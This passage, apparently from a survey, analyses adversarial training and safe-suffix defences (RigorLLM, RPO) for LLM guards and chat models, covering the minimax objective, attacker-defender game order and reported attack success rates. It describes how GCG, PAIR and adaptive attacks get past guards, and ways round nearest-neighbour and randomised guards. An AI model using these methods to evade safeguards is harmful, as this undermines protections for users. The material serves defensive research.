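The outer update seems to ignore something. The worst suffix depends on the weights, so one might expect the defender to have to work out how the suffix would change as the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows when this is unnecessary. For a single example, write $g(\theta, s) = L(\theta, x \oplus s, y)$ and $\phi(\theta) = \max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} g(\theta, s)$. The theorem requires that

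- the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ is non-empty and compact;
- $g$ is differentiable in $\theta$ for every $s$;
- the gradient $\nabla_\theta g(\theta, s)$ is continuous in $\theta$ and $s$ together.

Under these conditions, the rate at which $\phi$ changes as the weights move in direction $h$ is

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{s \in \mathcal{S}^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta g(\theta, s)$$

where $\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)$ contains all the suffixes that attain the maximum. If there is only one, $s^*$, then $\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta g(\theta, s^*)$. The defender can find the worst suffix, treat it as fixed and take an ordinary training step.

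Text satisfies the first condition, since any finite set is compact. The second and third are also less of a problem than they were for Mądry and colleagues, because many current language models use smooth functions where their networks had components with kinks. However, the formula requires exact maximisers, which a search such as GCG rarely finds. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2023 paper, gives a one-dimensional example in which the gradient at a poor inner solution is zero, so training stops even though the worst-case loss could still fall.

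Mądry and colleagues knew that PGD finds only local maxima, so they applied the theorem to a smaller set in which the local maximum is the global one. For a GCG-style search, the natural smaller set is the candidates it actually scored. The update then reduces the worst loss among those candidates, which is useful but much weaker than the original guarantee.

Even an exact maximiser can mislead the defender. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser reduces the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved this with a counterexample. The problem arises when several attacks tie. Suppose a guard has two adjustable weights, both currently zero, and two suffixes with losses

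$$g_A = 1 + \theta_1 + 2\theta_2, \qquad g_B = 1 + \theta_1 - 2\theta_2$$

Both losses start at 1. A defender who finds only suffix A steps against its gradient, to $(-0.1, -0.2)$. The loss on A falls to 0.5, but the loss on B rises to 1.3, so the worst-case loss increases. A smaller step in the same direction would also increase it. Reducing $\theta_1$ alone to $-0.1$ would have lowered both losses to 0.9, but the defender needs to know about both suffixes to see that.

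Minimax training tends to bring attacks close to an exact tie, because it pushes down the highest loss until another attack becomes equally damaging. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) raises the same problem for text classifiers. It is unclear how much the problem matters in practice. Latorre and colleagues' corrected method made robustness rise faster early in training on CIFAR-10, but ordinary PGD training did better on networks with two common components, ReLU and batch normalisation. They say current theory can't explain why.

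### What goes wrong with text

For images, PGD gives some reason to think that the inner search comes close to the maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. A much worse image could still exist, but these results suggest it would be hard to find with gradients.

Text offers much less reassurance because its tokens are discrete. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe discrete optimisation over prompts as extremely inefficient and close to random search. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tested two pre-GCG text searches on problems with known solutions, and the better one solved only 11.1% of them.

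A search that misses successful suffixes gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If $\hat{s}$ is the suffix it finds, then

$$L(\theta, x \oplus \hat{s}, y) \;\le\; \max_{s \in \mathcal{S}(x)} L(\theta, x \oplus s, y)$$

The defender wants to lower the right-hand side but can only measure the left. Suppose a search finds successful suffixes for 5% of harmful prompts. If it succeeds half the time when such a suffix exists, then successful suffixes exist for 10% of the prompts. If it succeeds only 11.1% of the time, they exist for 45%. Training can also lower the left-hand side by making suffixes harder to find without removing them. Giving the search more computation usually raises this lower bound. Howe and colleagues found that attack success increased smoothly with the attacker's compute, even against adversarially trained classifiers.

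That budget is a serious constraint during training. With GCG's original settings, attacking 1,000 prompts once each requires scoring 256 million candidates, and the defender has to repeat this as the weights change. Some defenders save and reuse partly optimised suffixes. Others search over the continuous vectors that represent tokens inside the model, which Fu and colleagues note takes less computation. But most of those vectors don't correspond to any real token, and the search in that space is also approximate.

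The allowed set is also hard to define. Limits on pixel changes work for images because a small enough change leaves a cat looking like a cat. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no comparable limit, since a model should never give harmful help, no matter how much the prompt differs from some original.

Allowing any added text doesn't solve the problem, because the text can change what a prompt means. "How do I kill" followed by "a frozen Python process" is a harmless question, and a guard should label it safe. But the minimax formula keeps the old label $y$, so the safe label would count as a successful attack, and training would teach the guard to flag harmless questions. Howe and colleagues assume that their attacks leave the correct label unchanged. This holds by construction for two of their tasks, and they checked a random sample by hand for the others. The assumption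 is reasonable for ten tokens of gibberish, but less so when an attacker writes fluent sentences.

A narrow set avoids most of these labelling errors, but the promise then covers fewer attacks. Some evidence suggests that robustness extends to longer suffixes than those used in training. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, training five chat models against 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every case. They also proved, for a simplified transformer doing linear regression, that resisting suffixes of length $M$ requires training on suffixes whose length grows only with $\sqrt{M}$. Neither result covers attacks that rewrite the request itself.

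*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) showed that the attack with the highest loss need not cause a mistake. This problem is milder for guards than for image classifiers. If a classifier with 1,000 classes spreads its probability almost evenly but puts the correct class slightly ahead, it is right, with a loss of about 6.9. If it gives the correct class just under 0.5 and one wrong class just over 0.5, it is wrong, with a loss of about 0.69. An attacker maximising the loss would choose the first case and fail. The paper therefore has the attacker maximise the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one, while the defender still minimises the usual loss.

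With only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", a higher loss always means a larger margin for the wrong label, so maximising one also maximises the other. This may not hold if the loss covers the model's whole vocabulary, because a suffix can then make "unsafe" less likely by making some irrelevant token, rather than "safe", more likely.

### What the defender can optimise

So far the defender has adjusted the guard's weights. This gives the defender the most freedom, and Danskin's theorem is useful only for this option, because weights can change by small amounts. The guard also needs enough capacity. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against strong attacks, some predicted the same class for every image, although they could learn to classify unaltered images accurately. A guard that failed this way would flag everything or nothing.

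The defender can instead leave the weights alone and add text $t$ to the input:

$$\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}(x)} L(\theta, x \oplus s \oplus t, y)\Big]$$

RigorLLM's safe suffix comes from an objective of this kind. RPO, which Nasr and colleagues describe as gradient-based prompt optimisation, applies a similar idea to chat models. Both players now search over tokens, so both searches are approximate. Missing the best $t$ leaves the defence weaker than it could have been, which a good test will show, whereas missing the best $s$ in the inner attack makes the defence look stronger than it is.

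The third option is to choose the guard's training data and let ordinary training determine the weights. The defender might add attacked prompts with the correct label, as Howe and colleagues do by building up a pool of attacks over successive rounds. If the data is a fixed collection of known jailbreaks, the objective has no inner maximum. The guard learns to handle those attacks, but the objective provides no bound on any others.

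### Who moves first

A small game shows why the order of choices matters. The defender can deploy guard G1 or G2, and the attacker can use attack A1 or A2. Each entry is a miss rate, the share of harmful prompts that get past the guard.

| | A1 | A2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| G2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Suppose the two sides take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last move. The attacker uses A2 against G1, and the miss rate is 0.8. The defender switches to G2, which lowers it to 0.2. The attacker switches to A1, which raises it to 0.7. The defender returns to G1, which lowers it to 0.1, and the cycle starts again. A defender who measures the miss rate just after retraining sees 0.1 or 0.2 every time and might well conclude that the training is working.

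*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that cycling can also happen in a game with more than two choices on each side, even when the classifier is linear. Suppose a feature averages 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, and the attacker can shift it by 0.5. After the attack the averages are −0.3 and 0.3, so retraining reverses the feature's weight, and the next attack shifts the averages the other way. The game has an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change. The classifier ignores such features there, but alternating best replies may never reach it. The proof assumes that the classifier retrains fully in each round, whereas practical training takes small steps, so the result shows a risk in the method without establishing that every guard will cycle.

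Keeping old attacks in the training data helps the defender keep detecting them, but a guard's average miss rate over the pool may still not reveal its worst case. If the pool contains equal numbers of A1 and A2 attacks, both guards miss 45% of them, so the average gives no reason to prefer G2, even though its worst case is better.

If the defender commits first and the attacker can see the choice, the best single guard is G2, with a miss rate of 0.7. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) uses the same order for network security, where the defender places protection and the attacker then plans the best route around it. This order also fits a guard with public weights. For multi-turn conversations, *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) adds that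 a reply which looks safe now may improve the attacker's chances later, so the defender has to plan ahead.

If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the guard after seeing the attack. A1 would then get a miss rate of 0.1 and A2 would get 0.2, so the attacker chooses A2. With the same guards and attacks as before, the miss rate falls from 0.7 to 0.2 because the defender now moves last.

Randomising can close this gap. Suppose the service uses G1 with probability $p$ and draws a guard for each prompt after the attacker has written it. The miss rates are

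$$\text{A1: } 0.1p + 0.7(1-p) = 0.7 - 0.6p, \qquad \text{A2: } 0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

Both equal 0.45 at $p = 5/12$. An attacker who uses A1 and A2 equally often also guarantees 0.45 against either guard, so 0.45 is the value of the game whichever side announces its probabilities first. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) describes a game between a classifier and an attacker in which a randomised classifier can beat any fixed one in the worst case. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, showed that the order of play doesn't change the value of the game when both sides can randomise.

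For a guard, the 0.45 holds only if the attacker gets one try. Someone who can resend the same A2 prompt until the service draws G1 will get at least 80% of harmful prompts through. Running both guards and blocking anything either flags would hold the miss rate to at most 0.1 against A1 and 0.2 against A2, but it would also combine their false positives. The attacker would then search for text that passes both.

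With a static test set, the attacker moves first, because the attacks are fixed before the defender trains the guard, chooses its threshold and decides which version to publish. In the game, G1 would score best on a test set of A1 attacks, with a miss rate of 0.1. Once G1 is in use, an attacker who can study it switches to A2, and the miss rate rises to 0.8.

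## Appending an optimised safe suffix: RigorLLM and RPO

Two papers from 2024 optimise a safe suffix against adversarial ones without changing the model's weights. Yuan and colleagues made such a suffix one part of RigorLLM, a guard built around Llama Guard. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, introduced RPO, which puts the suffix in the prompt of the protected model. RigorLLM detected almost every attacked prompt in its tests, but this was mostly due to a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses no minimax training.

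### How RigorLLM finds its suffix

Let $x$ be the user's input, $s$ the adversarial suffix and $t$ the safe suffix, which comes last. Yuan and colleagues' objective is then

$$\min_{t} \, \max_{s} \; p(\text{"Sure"} \mid x \oplus s \oplus t)$$

"Sure" stands in for the opening phrase of agreement that GCG usually targets. The attacker tries to raise its probability and the defender tries to lower it. Yuan and colleagues ran both searches on Vicuna-7B, using GCG with its default settings:

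1. They hold the safe suffix fixed and change the adversarial suffix for a set number of steps, to make "Sure" more likely.
2. They hold the adversarial suffix fixed and change the safe suffix for a set number of steps, to make "Sure" less likely.
3. After repeating these two steps, they discard the adversarial suffix and keep the safe one.

All of this happens before the guard is deployed. After deployment, RigorLLM appends the safe suffix to each input, which takes very little computation.

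The defender could also leave out the adversary and look for a suffix that makes "Sure" less likely on plain harmful requests. Yuan and colleagues say this can help too. They include the adversary as a kind of data augmentation, to make the safe suffix generalise better, which is a more modest aim than the formula suggests. The safe suffix is optimised against one adversarial suffix at a time, and the procedure doesn't ensure that it still works against earlier ones. The search could therefore cycle, as the defender did between G1 and G2 in the previous section.

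### Nearest neighbours, generated examples and fusion

After adding the suffix, RigorLLM combines predictions from Llama Guard and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a prompt based on the stored, labelled examples closest to it. The classifier measures closeness using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Yuan and colleagues use Llama Guard's internal state at the last token as the embedding.

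The stored examples cover 20 harmful categories and one benign one. The harmful examples are the 330 instructions in HEx-PHI, a safety dataset, plus samples from two moderation datasets. The benign examples include 1,080 queries from HotpotQA and MT-bench, two sets of ordinary questions and tasks.

The reasoning is that an adversarial suffix can change a model's reply without changing what the request means, so the request's embedding should move little. How far it can move without changing the label depends on the stored examples. Suppose the classifier uses only the nearest neighbour, and a harmful prompt lies at distance $a$ from the nearest harmful example and $b$ from the nearest benign one. By the triangle inequality, the label can't change if the suffix moves the embedding by less than $(b-a)/2$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, any move shorter than 1 leaves the label unchanged.

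A few hundred examples leave large gaps, which makes $a$ large and the margin small. Yuan and colleagues fill the gaps with artificial harmful examples, which they generate with Langevin dynamics, a method that follows a gradient while adding random noise. Each artificial example $x$ is a sequence of scores over the vocabulary instead of actual tokens. Its energy $E(x)$ is low if its embedding resembles those of the real examples in one harmful category and if Llama 2 would consider it fluent. Each step updates the example as follows:

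$$x^{(n+1)} = x^{(n)} - \eta \nabla E(x^{(n)}) + \epsilon^{(n)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\epsilon^{(n)}$ is the noise, which keeps the examples varied. The method never turns the generated examples into text, because the classifier only needs their embeddings. All of them are harmful. They shrink $a$ for harmful prompts, but also for benign prompts near a harmful category, so they could raise the false positive rate.

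RigorLLM also asks a language model for paraphrases and summaries of the input. It averages each classifier's probabilities over the original and the rewritten versions, and then combines the two averages with a weight $\alpha$:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \alpha \, p_{\text{kNN}} + (1-\alpha) \, p_{\text{Llama Guard}}$$

This helps with the attacked request from the first section. Llama Guard gave it an unsafe probability of only 0.073, but the nearest-neighbour classifier gave it 0.938. With equal weights, the average would be 0.506, just enough to flag the request at a threshold of 0.5. The safe suffix raised the two probabilities to 0.202 and 1.0, for an average of 0.601, though Llama Guard on its own would still have passed the request.

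Averaging the numbers works better than giving the neighbours to a language model as text. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia, retrieves similar examples and puts them in the prompt of the model that makes the decision. In one case Yuan and colleagues describe, the retrieved examples pointed to the correct harmful category, but the attacked model still classified the request as an ordinary task.

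With three rewritten versions, RigorLLM took 1.02 seconds per prompt on one A6000 Ada GPU. The nearest-neighbour search took 0.06 seconds of this.

### Which part did the work

On the 100 AdvBench requests described in the first section, RigorLLM had an HDR of 100% without an attack and 99 to 100% under the three GCG strings and AutoDAN. Llama Guard scored 65 to 79% under the same attacks, and NeMo Guardrails fell from 94% without an attack to between 47 and 66%.

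Yuan and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Each attack uses the same 100 requests, so the last column shows the number of misses out of 400 attacked prompts.

| Version | GCG string 1 | GCG string 2 | GCG string 3 | AutoDAN | Mean HDR | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RigorLLM | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 1 |
| Without safe suffix | 96% | 96% | 98% | 100% | 97.5% | 10 |
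| Without nearest neighbours | 81% | 75% | 79% | 72% | 76.8% | 93 |
| Without Llama Guard's verdict | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 1 |
| Without paraphrases and summaries | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 1 |
| Llama Guard alone | 79% | 70% | 77% | 65% | 72.8% | 109 |

The safe suffix reduced the misses from 10 to 1. This 90% reduction affects only about 2% of the attacked prompts, because the nearest-neighbour classifier had already caught almost all of them.

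The version without nearest neighbours is a better test of the suffix because it leaves plenty of room for improvement. It still has the safe suffix, the paraphrases and Llama Guard, and it missed 93 prompts, while Llama Guard alone missed 109. The suffix and the paraphrases together therefore reduced the number of missed prompts by 16. If the paraphrases contributed to that reduction, the suffix's share is smaller.

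Even this comparison provides little evidence about minimax optimisation itself, because Yuan and colleagues removed the whole suffix and did not test one made without an adversary. Such a suffix might have rescued the same nine prompts in the full system.

The result in the row without Llama Guard's verdict still depends heavily on Llama Guard's network, because the nearest-neighbour classifier uses that network's internal state. It suggests that these attacks changed Llama Guard's final verdict but left enough information inside the network to recognise the request as harmful.

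Llama Guard's verdict is more useful on ordinary content than under attack. On the OpenAI Moderation Dataset, tested without attacks, removing the verdict lowered RigorLLM's F1 score from 79.1% to 73.1%. Removing the paraphrases, which had made no difference under attack, lowered it most, to 72.3%, while removing the suffix lowered it only to 78.4%. The full system also beat Llama Guard alone, which scored 73.8%, but RigorLLM had an advantage because its stored examples included samples from the same dataset.

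### Weaknesses in the objective and the test

The safe suffix aims at the wrong target for a guard. Its objective makes Vicuna-7B less likely to begin with "Sure", whereas RigorLLM needs Llama Guard to give a higher unsafe probability and the embedding to land near harmful examples. Vicuna and Llama Guard both descend from Meta's Llama models, which may help the suffix transfer, but the objective does nothing to ensure it. There is also no term for benign inputs, so a suffix that made Vicuna refuse everything would get a perfect score. An objective for Llama Guard itself might look like this:

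$$\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful } x}\Big[\max_{s} -\log p_{\text{unsafe}}(x \oplus s \oplus t)\Big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{benign } x}\big[-\log p_{\text{safe}}(x \oplus t)\big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty for false positives. Llama Guard's weights are public, so a defender could run this search with the same algorithm.

The test attacks were also optimised on other models, without any feedback from RigorLLM. Yuan and colleagues took two GCG strings that Zou and colleagues had optimised against Vicuna and Guanaco, made the third on Vicuna-7B, and ran AutoDAN on Llama-2-7B. The GCG strings were made in much the same way as the inner attack, which ran GCG on Vicuna-7B. AutoDAN was the only different kind of attack, and RigorLLM caught all of its prompts with or without the suffix, so the results show no benefit from the suffix against an unfamiliar type of attack.

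An adaptive attacker could also target the nearest-neighbour classifier. The margin $(b-a)/2$ limits how far the embedding can move before its label can change, but nothing limits how far a short piece of text can move it. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that nearest-neighbour classifiers resist adversarial noise, but that work concerns small shifts in the space where the classifier measures distance. Here a neural network maps the text into that space, and anyone with its weights can compute gradients through it. The classifier may have done so well because none of the attacks tried to move the embedding.

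Yuan and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack. They acknowledge that RigorLLM "could be attacked by future strong adaptive attacks" and leave the question for future research.

*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a nearest-neighbour guard that searches a model's internal activations and needs no fine-tuning. The paper also reports that nearest-neighbour search over ordinary sentence embeddings was close to chance at detecting answers that a source passage did not support, since a true and a false answer about the same passage can look almost identical.

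### RPO's objective and algorithm

RPO, short for Robust Prompt Optimization, has no separate classifier. Its safe suffix goes after the user's input, as part of the system prompt, and is meant to make the protected model refuse harmful requests. The objective uses two losses. For an attacked prompt $\tilde{x}$ and a suffix $t$,

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}} = -\log p(y^{\star} \mid \tilde{x} \oplus t), \qquad \mathcal{L}^{\text{safe}} = -\log p(y' \mid \tilde{x} \oplus t)$$

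where $y^{\star}$ is a reply that goes along with the request and $y'$ is a refusal. The attacker picks the jailbreak with the lowest adversarial loss from a set $\mathcal{A}(x)$, and the defender picks the suffix that gives the lowest safe loss on that jailbreak:

$$\min_{t} \; \mathcal{L}^{\text{safe}}(\tilde{x}^{\star} \oplus t), \qquad \tilde{x}^{\star} = \arg\min_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}(\tilde{x} \oplus t)$$

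Zhou and colleagues call this a minimax objective, but the attacker and defender have different losses. Suppose that one jailbreak gives the agreeing reply a probability of 0.3 and the refusal 0.6, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.1. RPO trains on the first because agreement is more likely, whereas an attacker maximising the defender's loss would choose the second because refusal is less likely. RPO's choice is better if the model's remaining replies to the second jailbreak are harmless changes of subject, but if they are harmful answers in different words, the second jailbreak is the more dangerous attack and RPO does not train on it.

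Zhou and colleagues optimised a 20-token suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 25 instructions from AdvBench. Every 50 steps, they generated new GCG and PAIR jailbreaks with the current safe suffix in place, and added handwritten ones from the website Jailbreak Chat. For each instruction, they kept the jailbreak with the lowest adversarial loss. Between these selections, they updated the suffix to lower the safe loss, using a GCG-style search that tried 64 candidates per step. They ran 500 steps, so they selected new attacks only about ten times.

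This inner attack is stronger than RigorLLM's in one respect, because it compares several kinds of jailbreak. The search took a few hours on one A100 GPU. Zhou and colleagues put the computation at about an eighth of that needed to find a GCG attack suffix, and they attribute the reduction to models' existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. But trying 64 candidates per step instead of GCG's 512 would by itself account for a factor of eight.

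The paper's theoretical results offer limited reassurance. One says that the chance of the measured benefit on $n$ instructions exceeding the true average benefit by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. With 25 instructions, the chance of overestimating the benefit by at least 20 points could be as high as 13.5%. Another result concerns attacks not used to optimise the suffix. It compares the defended model under the training attacks with the undefended model under the new attacks, so it doesn't establish how the defended model would do against a new attack. For the same reason, the bound improves as the new attacks get stronger, which contradicts the paper's own explanation that protection may degrade.

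### RPO's results

Zhou and colleagues used two benchmarks, JailbreakBench with 100 harmful behaviours and HarmBench with 400. The table gives attack success rates without and with the same suffix, which they transferred from Llama-2-7B to the other models.

| Protected model | PAIR on JailbreakBench | PAIR on HarmBench | Average of six attacks on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82% → 16% | 50.3% → 32.5% | 48.0% → 29.6% |
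| Llama-2-7B | 4% → 0% | 9.4% → 5.0% | 9.7% → 3.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 6% | 36.3% → 29.4% | 27.2% → 18.5% |
| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 33.8% → 31.2% | 19.2% → 15.7% |

The same suffix lowered PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 by 44 points on JailbreakBench but by less than 3 on HarmBench. Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on HarmBench partly to kinds of requests that the 25 training instructions don't cover, such as copyright infringement. The two evaluations also used different judges. On JailbreakBench, the judge was Llama Guard, which Chao and colleagues had found to miss many real jailbreaks.

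GCG's success rate on JailbreakBench fell to zero on every model, including Vicuna, where it had been 58%. Handwritten jailbreaks still succeeded on 70% of requests to Vicuna, down from 79%, even though RPO had trained on jailbreaks from the same website. Having a model rephrase the prompt instead cut the rate to 15%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna had too little safety training for the suffix to work with.

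The zero attack success rate for Llama-2-7B is a small improvement, because PAIR succeeded only 4% of the time without any defence. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should measure how much a defence adds to a model's own alignment, because the attack success rate with the defence can depend mostly on that alignment.

Zhou and colleagues also ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models. The attack success rate on Vicuna rose from 0% to 1% for GCG and from 16% to 20% for PAIR, and it stayed at 0% on Llama-2-7B. But RPO had used the same two algorithms for its inner attack, and Nasr and colleagues later reached success rates of 96% and 98% against RPO with other attacks.

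A related defence weakened more in its developers' own adaptive test. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, put 15 optimised tokens before the user's input. They also alternated between attack and defence, but added a loss on benign questions to keep the model useful. On Vicuna-7B, their prefix cut GCG's success rate from 92% to 1% and AutoDAN's from 72% to 5%. When the attacker knew the prefix and optimised against it, the rates were 23% and 37%, still much lower than with no defence. Mo and colleagues consider robustness to such attackers more an ideal than a practical goal, and they designed the prefix for settings where it stays secret.

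### An independent test on five models

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, tested RPO on five models with nine types of harmful prompt, 230 examples of each. They also used 500 benign prompts that sound harmful, such as one from a student who "bombed" a test and wants to apologise to the professor. The benign pass rate is the share of these that the model answered helpfully.

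| Protected model | ASR without RPO | ASR with RPO | Benign pass rate without RPO | Benign pass rate with RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.8% | 2.6% | 94.5% | 70.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.6% | 3.5% | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.4% | 3.0% | 90.9% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59.5% | 58.0% | 91.5% | 97.6% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 71.2% | 71.4% | 96.5% | 89.2% |

RPO barely helped the two models that most needed it. This fits Zhou and colleagues' explanation that the suffix strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse. The suffix seems to have strengthened that tendency far too much in Vicuna, since the model also refused most of the harmless prompts.

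The two teams report different effects on ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues saw no unnecessary refusals. Vicuna-13B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, went from 50% to 49%, although its conversation rating on MT-Bench fell from 6.57 to 5.96 out of 10. Obidov and colleagues found that the same model's MMLU score fell from 54.7% to 26.0%, about the same as guessing among four options. Every fixed prompt defence they tried lowered MMLU scores, often by more than ten points, so part of the difference between the teams' results might come from how they ran the test.

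Obidov and colleagues compared RPO with their own defence, which adapts to each input. A small network reads the model's internal state partway through processing the prompt and produces a vector that joins the input to the later layers. This kept attack success at or below 1.4% on all five models, with benign pass rates above 93%. When they replaced the adaptive vector with a fixed one at the same layer, attack success on OpenChat rose to 79%, so the defence depended on adapting to the input. In effect, the small network has to recognise harmful prompts, as a guard model does, and it might be just as vulnerable to an attacker who optimises against it.

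A fixed suffix is still a common point of comparison. In November 2026, *Beyond the Prompt* used RPO as a baseline defence for diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually refining it instead of writing from left to right.

### Protecting a prompt and protecting a guard

RPO and RigorLLM search for suffixes in similar ways but use them differently. RPO adds its suffix to the protected model's prompt, so it can affect every benign reply. Zhou and colleagues found that the model sometimes mentioned the suffix to the user, mostly after short instructions, and they suggest adding it only to longer prompts. RPO would then provide no defence against short jailbreaks. A guard's suffix, as in RigorLLM, never reaches the protected model, so it can cause false positives but can't make an answer worse.

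RigorLLM's suffix is for a guard model, so it should target the guard's verdict. Its "Sure" objective would suit RPO better, because RPO's suffix is meant to stop a chat model from agreeing.

It is harder for a guard's suffix to be useful because the operator can also change the threshold. If a safe suffix raised the "unsafe" logit relative to the "safe" one by the same amount for every input, the guard would catch more attacks, but lowering the threshold would give exactly the same verdicts. In Yuan and colleagues' example, the suffix raised Llama Guard's unsafe probability from 0.073 to 0.202, a shift of about 1.17 in the difference between the logits. The same shift on every input would be equivalent to lowering the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.24.

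The suffix is useful only if it raises the scores of harmful prompts more than those of benign ones. Comparing detection rates at the same false positive rate would test this, as would a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. Yuan and colleagues report one such measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, for unattacked prompts from the OpenAI Moderation Dataset. The area was 0.841 with the suffix and 0.842 without it. They give no equivalent figure for attacked prompts, where the suffix is supposed to help, because that test contained no benign prompts.

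## Training the classifier on suffix attacks

Unlike adding a safe suffix, adversarial training changes the guard's weights. Howe and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers of widely varying sizes, using GCG as the inner attack. Two earlier projects drew their attacks from sources that needed less compute, namely human contractors and suffixes prepared in advance.

### Human attackers and ready-made suffixes

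*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, trained to filter a story-writing model. The classifier read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and had to flag any continuation that introduced a physical injury. The team attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each one. In the first, contractors wrote continuations that introduced an injury but were scored as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these continuations, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier still scored as safe. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential tokens and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the classifier's score. This is close to GCG, except that a person chose the edits and made sure the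 text still described an injury.

The training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. On ordinary stories, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations both before and after the training. Attacks that beat the final version also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so retraining had not created many new weaknesses. The cycling described in the section on the minimax objective doesn't seem to have happened, perhaps because each version trained on all the earlier attacks. But a contractor with the tool could still break the final version in under half an hour, and when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had.

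The low miss rate also depended on a threshold of about 0.002, at which the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. These rejections did little harm because a story generator can write another sentence, but a guard that blocked a quarter of harmless prompts would be useless.

Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2024), in *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, looked for a way to generate training attacks with less compute. They trained Adversarial Prompt Shield, a classifier with 66 million parameters, without attacking the classifier itself. They trained one version on texts ending in random strings. For the other, they also took a single GCG-like step on a chat model, replacing every token of the suffix at once. This took about 2 seconds per suffix, compared with 61 to 102 seconds for full GCG.

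Adding random suffixes to AdvBench requests lowered the F1 score of the classifier trained without suffixes from 92.2% to 42.6%. Both suffix-trained versions scored 100%. With GCG suffixes, 44.9% of harmful requests succeeded against the chat model Falcon on its own. That fell to 1.3% with the version trained on random strings in front of Falcon, and to zero with the other suffix-trained version.

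Kim and colleagues had optimised these GCG suffixes on chat models, not on the classifier, so the attack was a transferred one. A shortcut may also partly explain the perfect score. The one-step suffixes appeared only on AdvBench requests, all of which are harmful, so the classifier could have learned to associate strings of this type with "unsafe". The random-string version could not have learned this shortcut, because its strings appeared on both safe and unsafe texts.

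### Attacking the current classifier in every round

Howe and colleagues attacked the classifier itself, and did so again after each update. They used two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that scores the possible labels. After ordinary fine-tuning on 20,000 labelled examples, they adversarially trained Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 classifiers with 0.5 to 7 billion. Each round has three steps:

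1. Run GCG on 200 training examples, with a separate search for each against the current classifier, and add the results to a pool of attacked examples.
2. Build a training set of 1,000 examples, with up to 800 from the pool and the rest unattacked.
3. Train the classifier on this set and save a copy for testing.

The first round therefore uses 200 attacked and 800 unattacked examples, and the fourth uses 800 and 200. From the fifth round on, the pool holds more than 800 examples, so the procedure has to choose among them. It ranks them by loss and by how recent they are, averages the two ranks into a score $r_i$, and favours high scores by giving each example the weight

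$$w_i = e^{0.005\, r_i}$$

An example 139 places above another has twice the weight, since $e^{0.005 \times 139} \approx 2$. The classifier thus trains mostly on attacks that are recent or still effective, but also on some old ones, which should make cycling less likely. The procedure therefore follows the minimax objective only loosely, because most of the attacked examples in a later round come from searches against earlier versions of the classifier.

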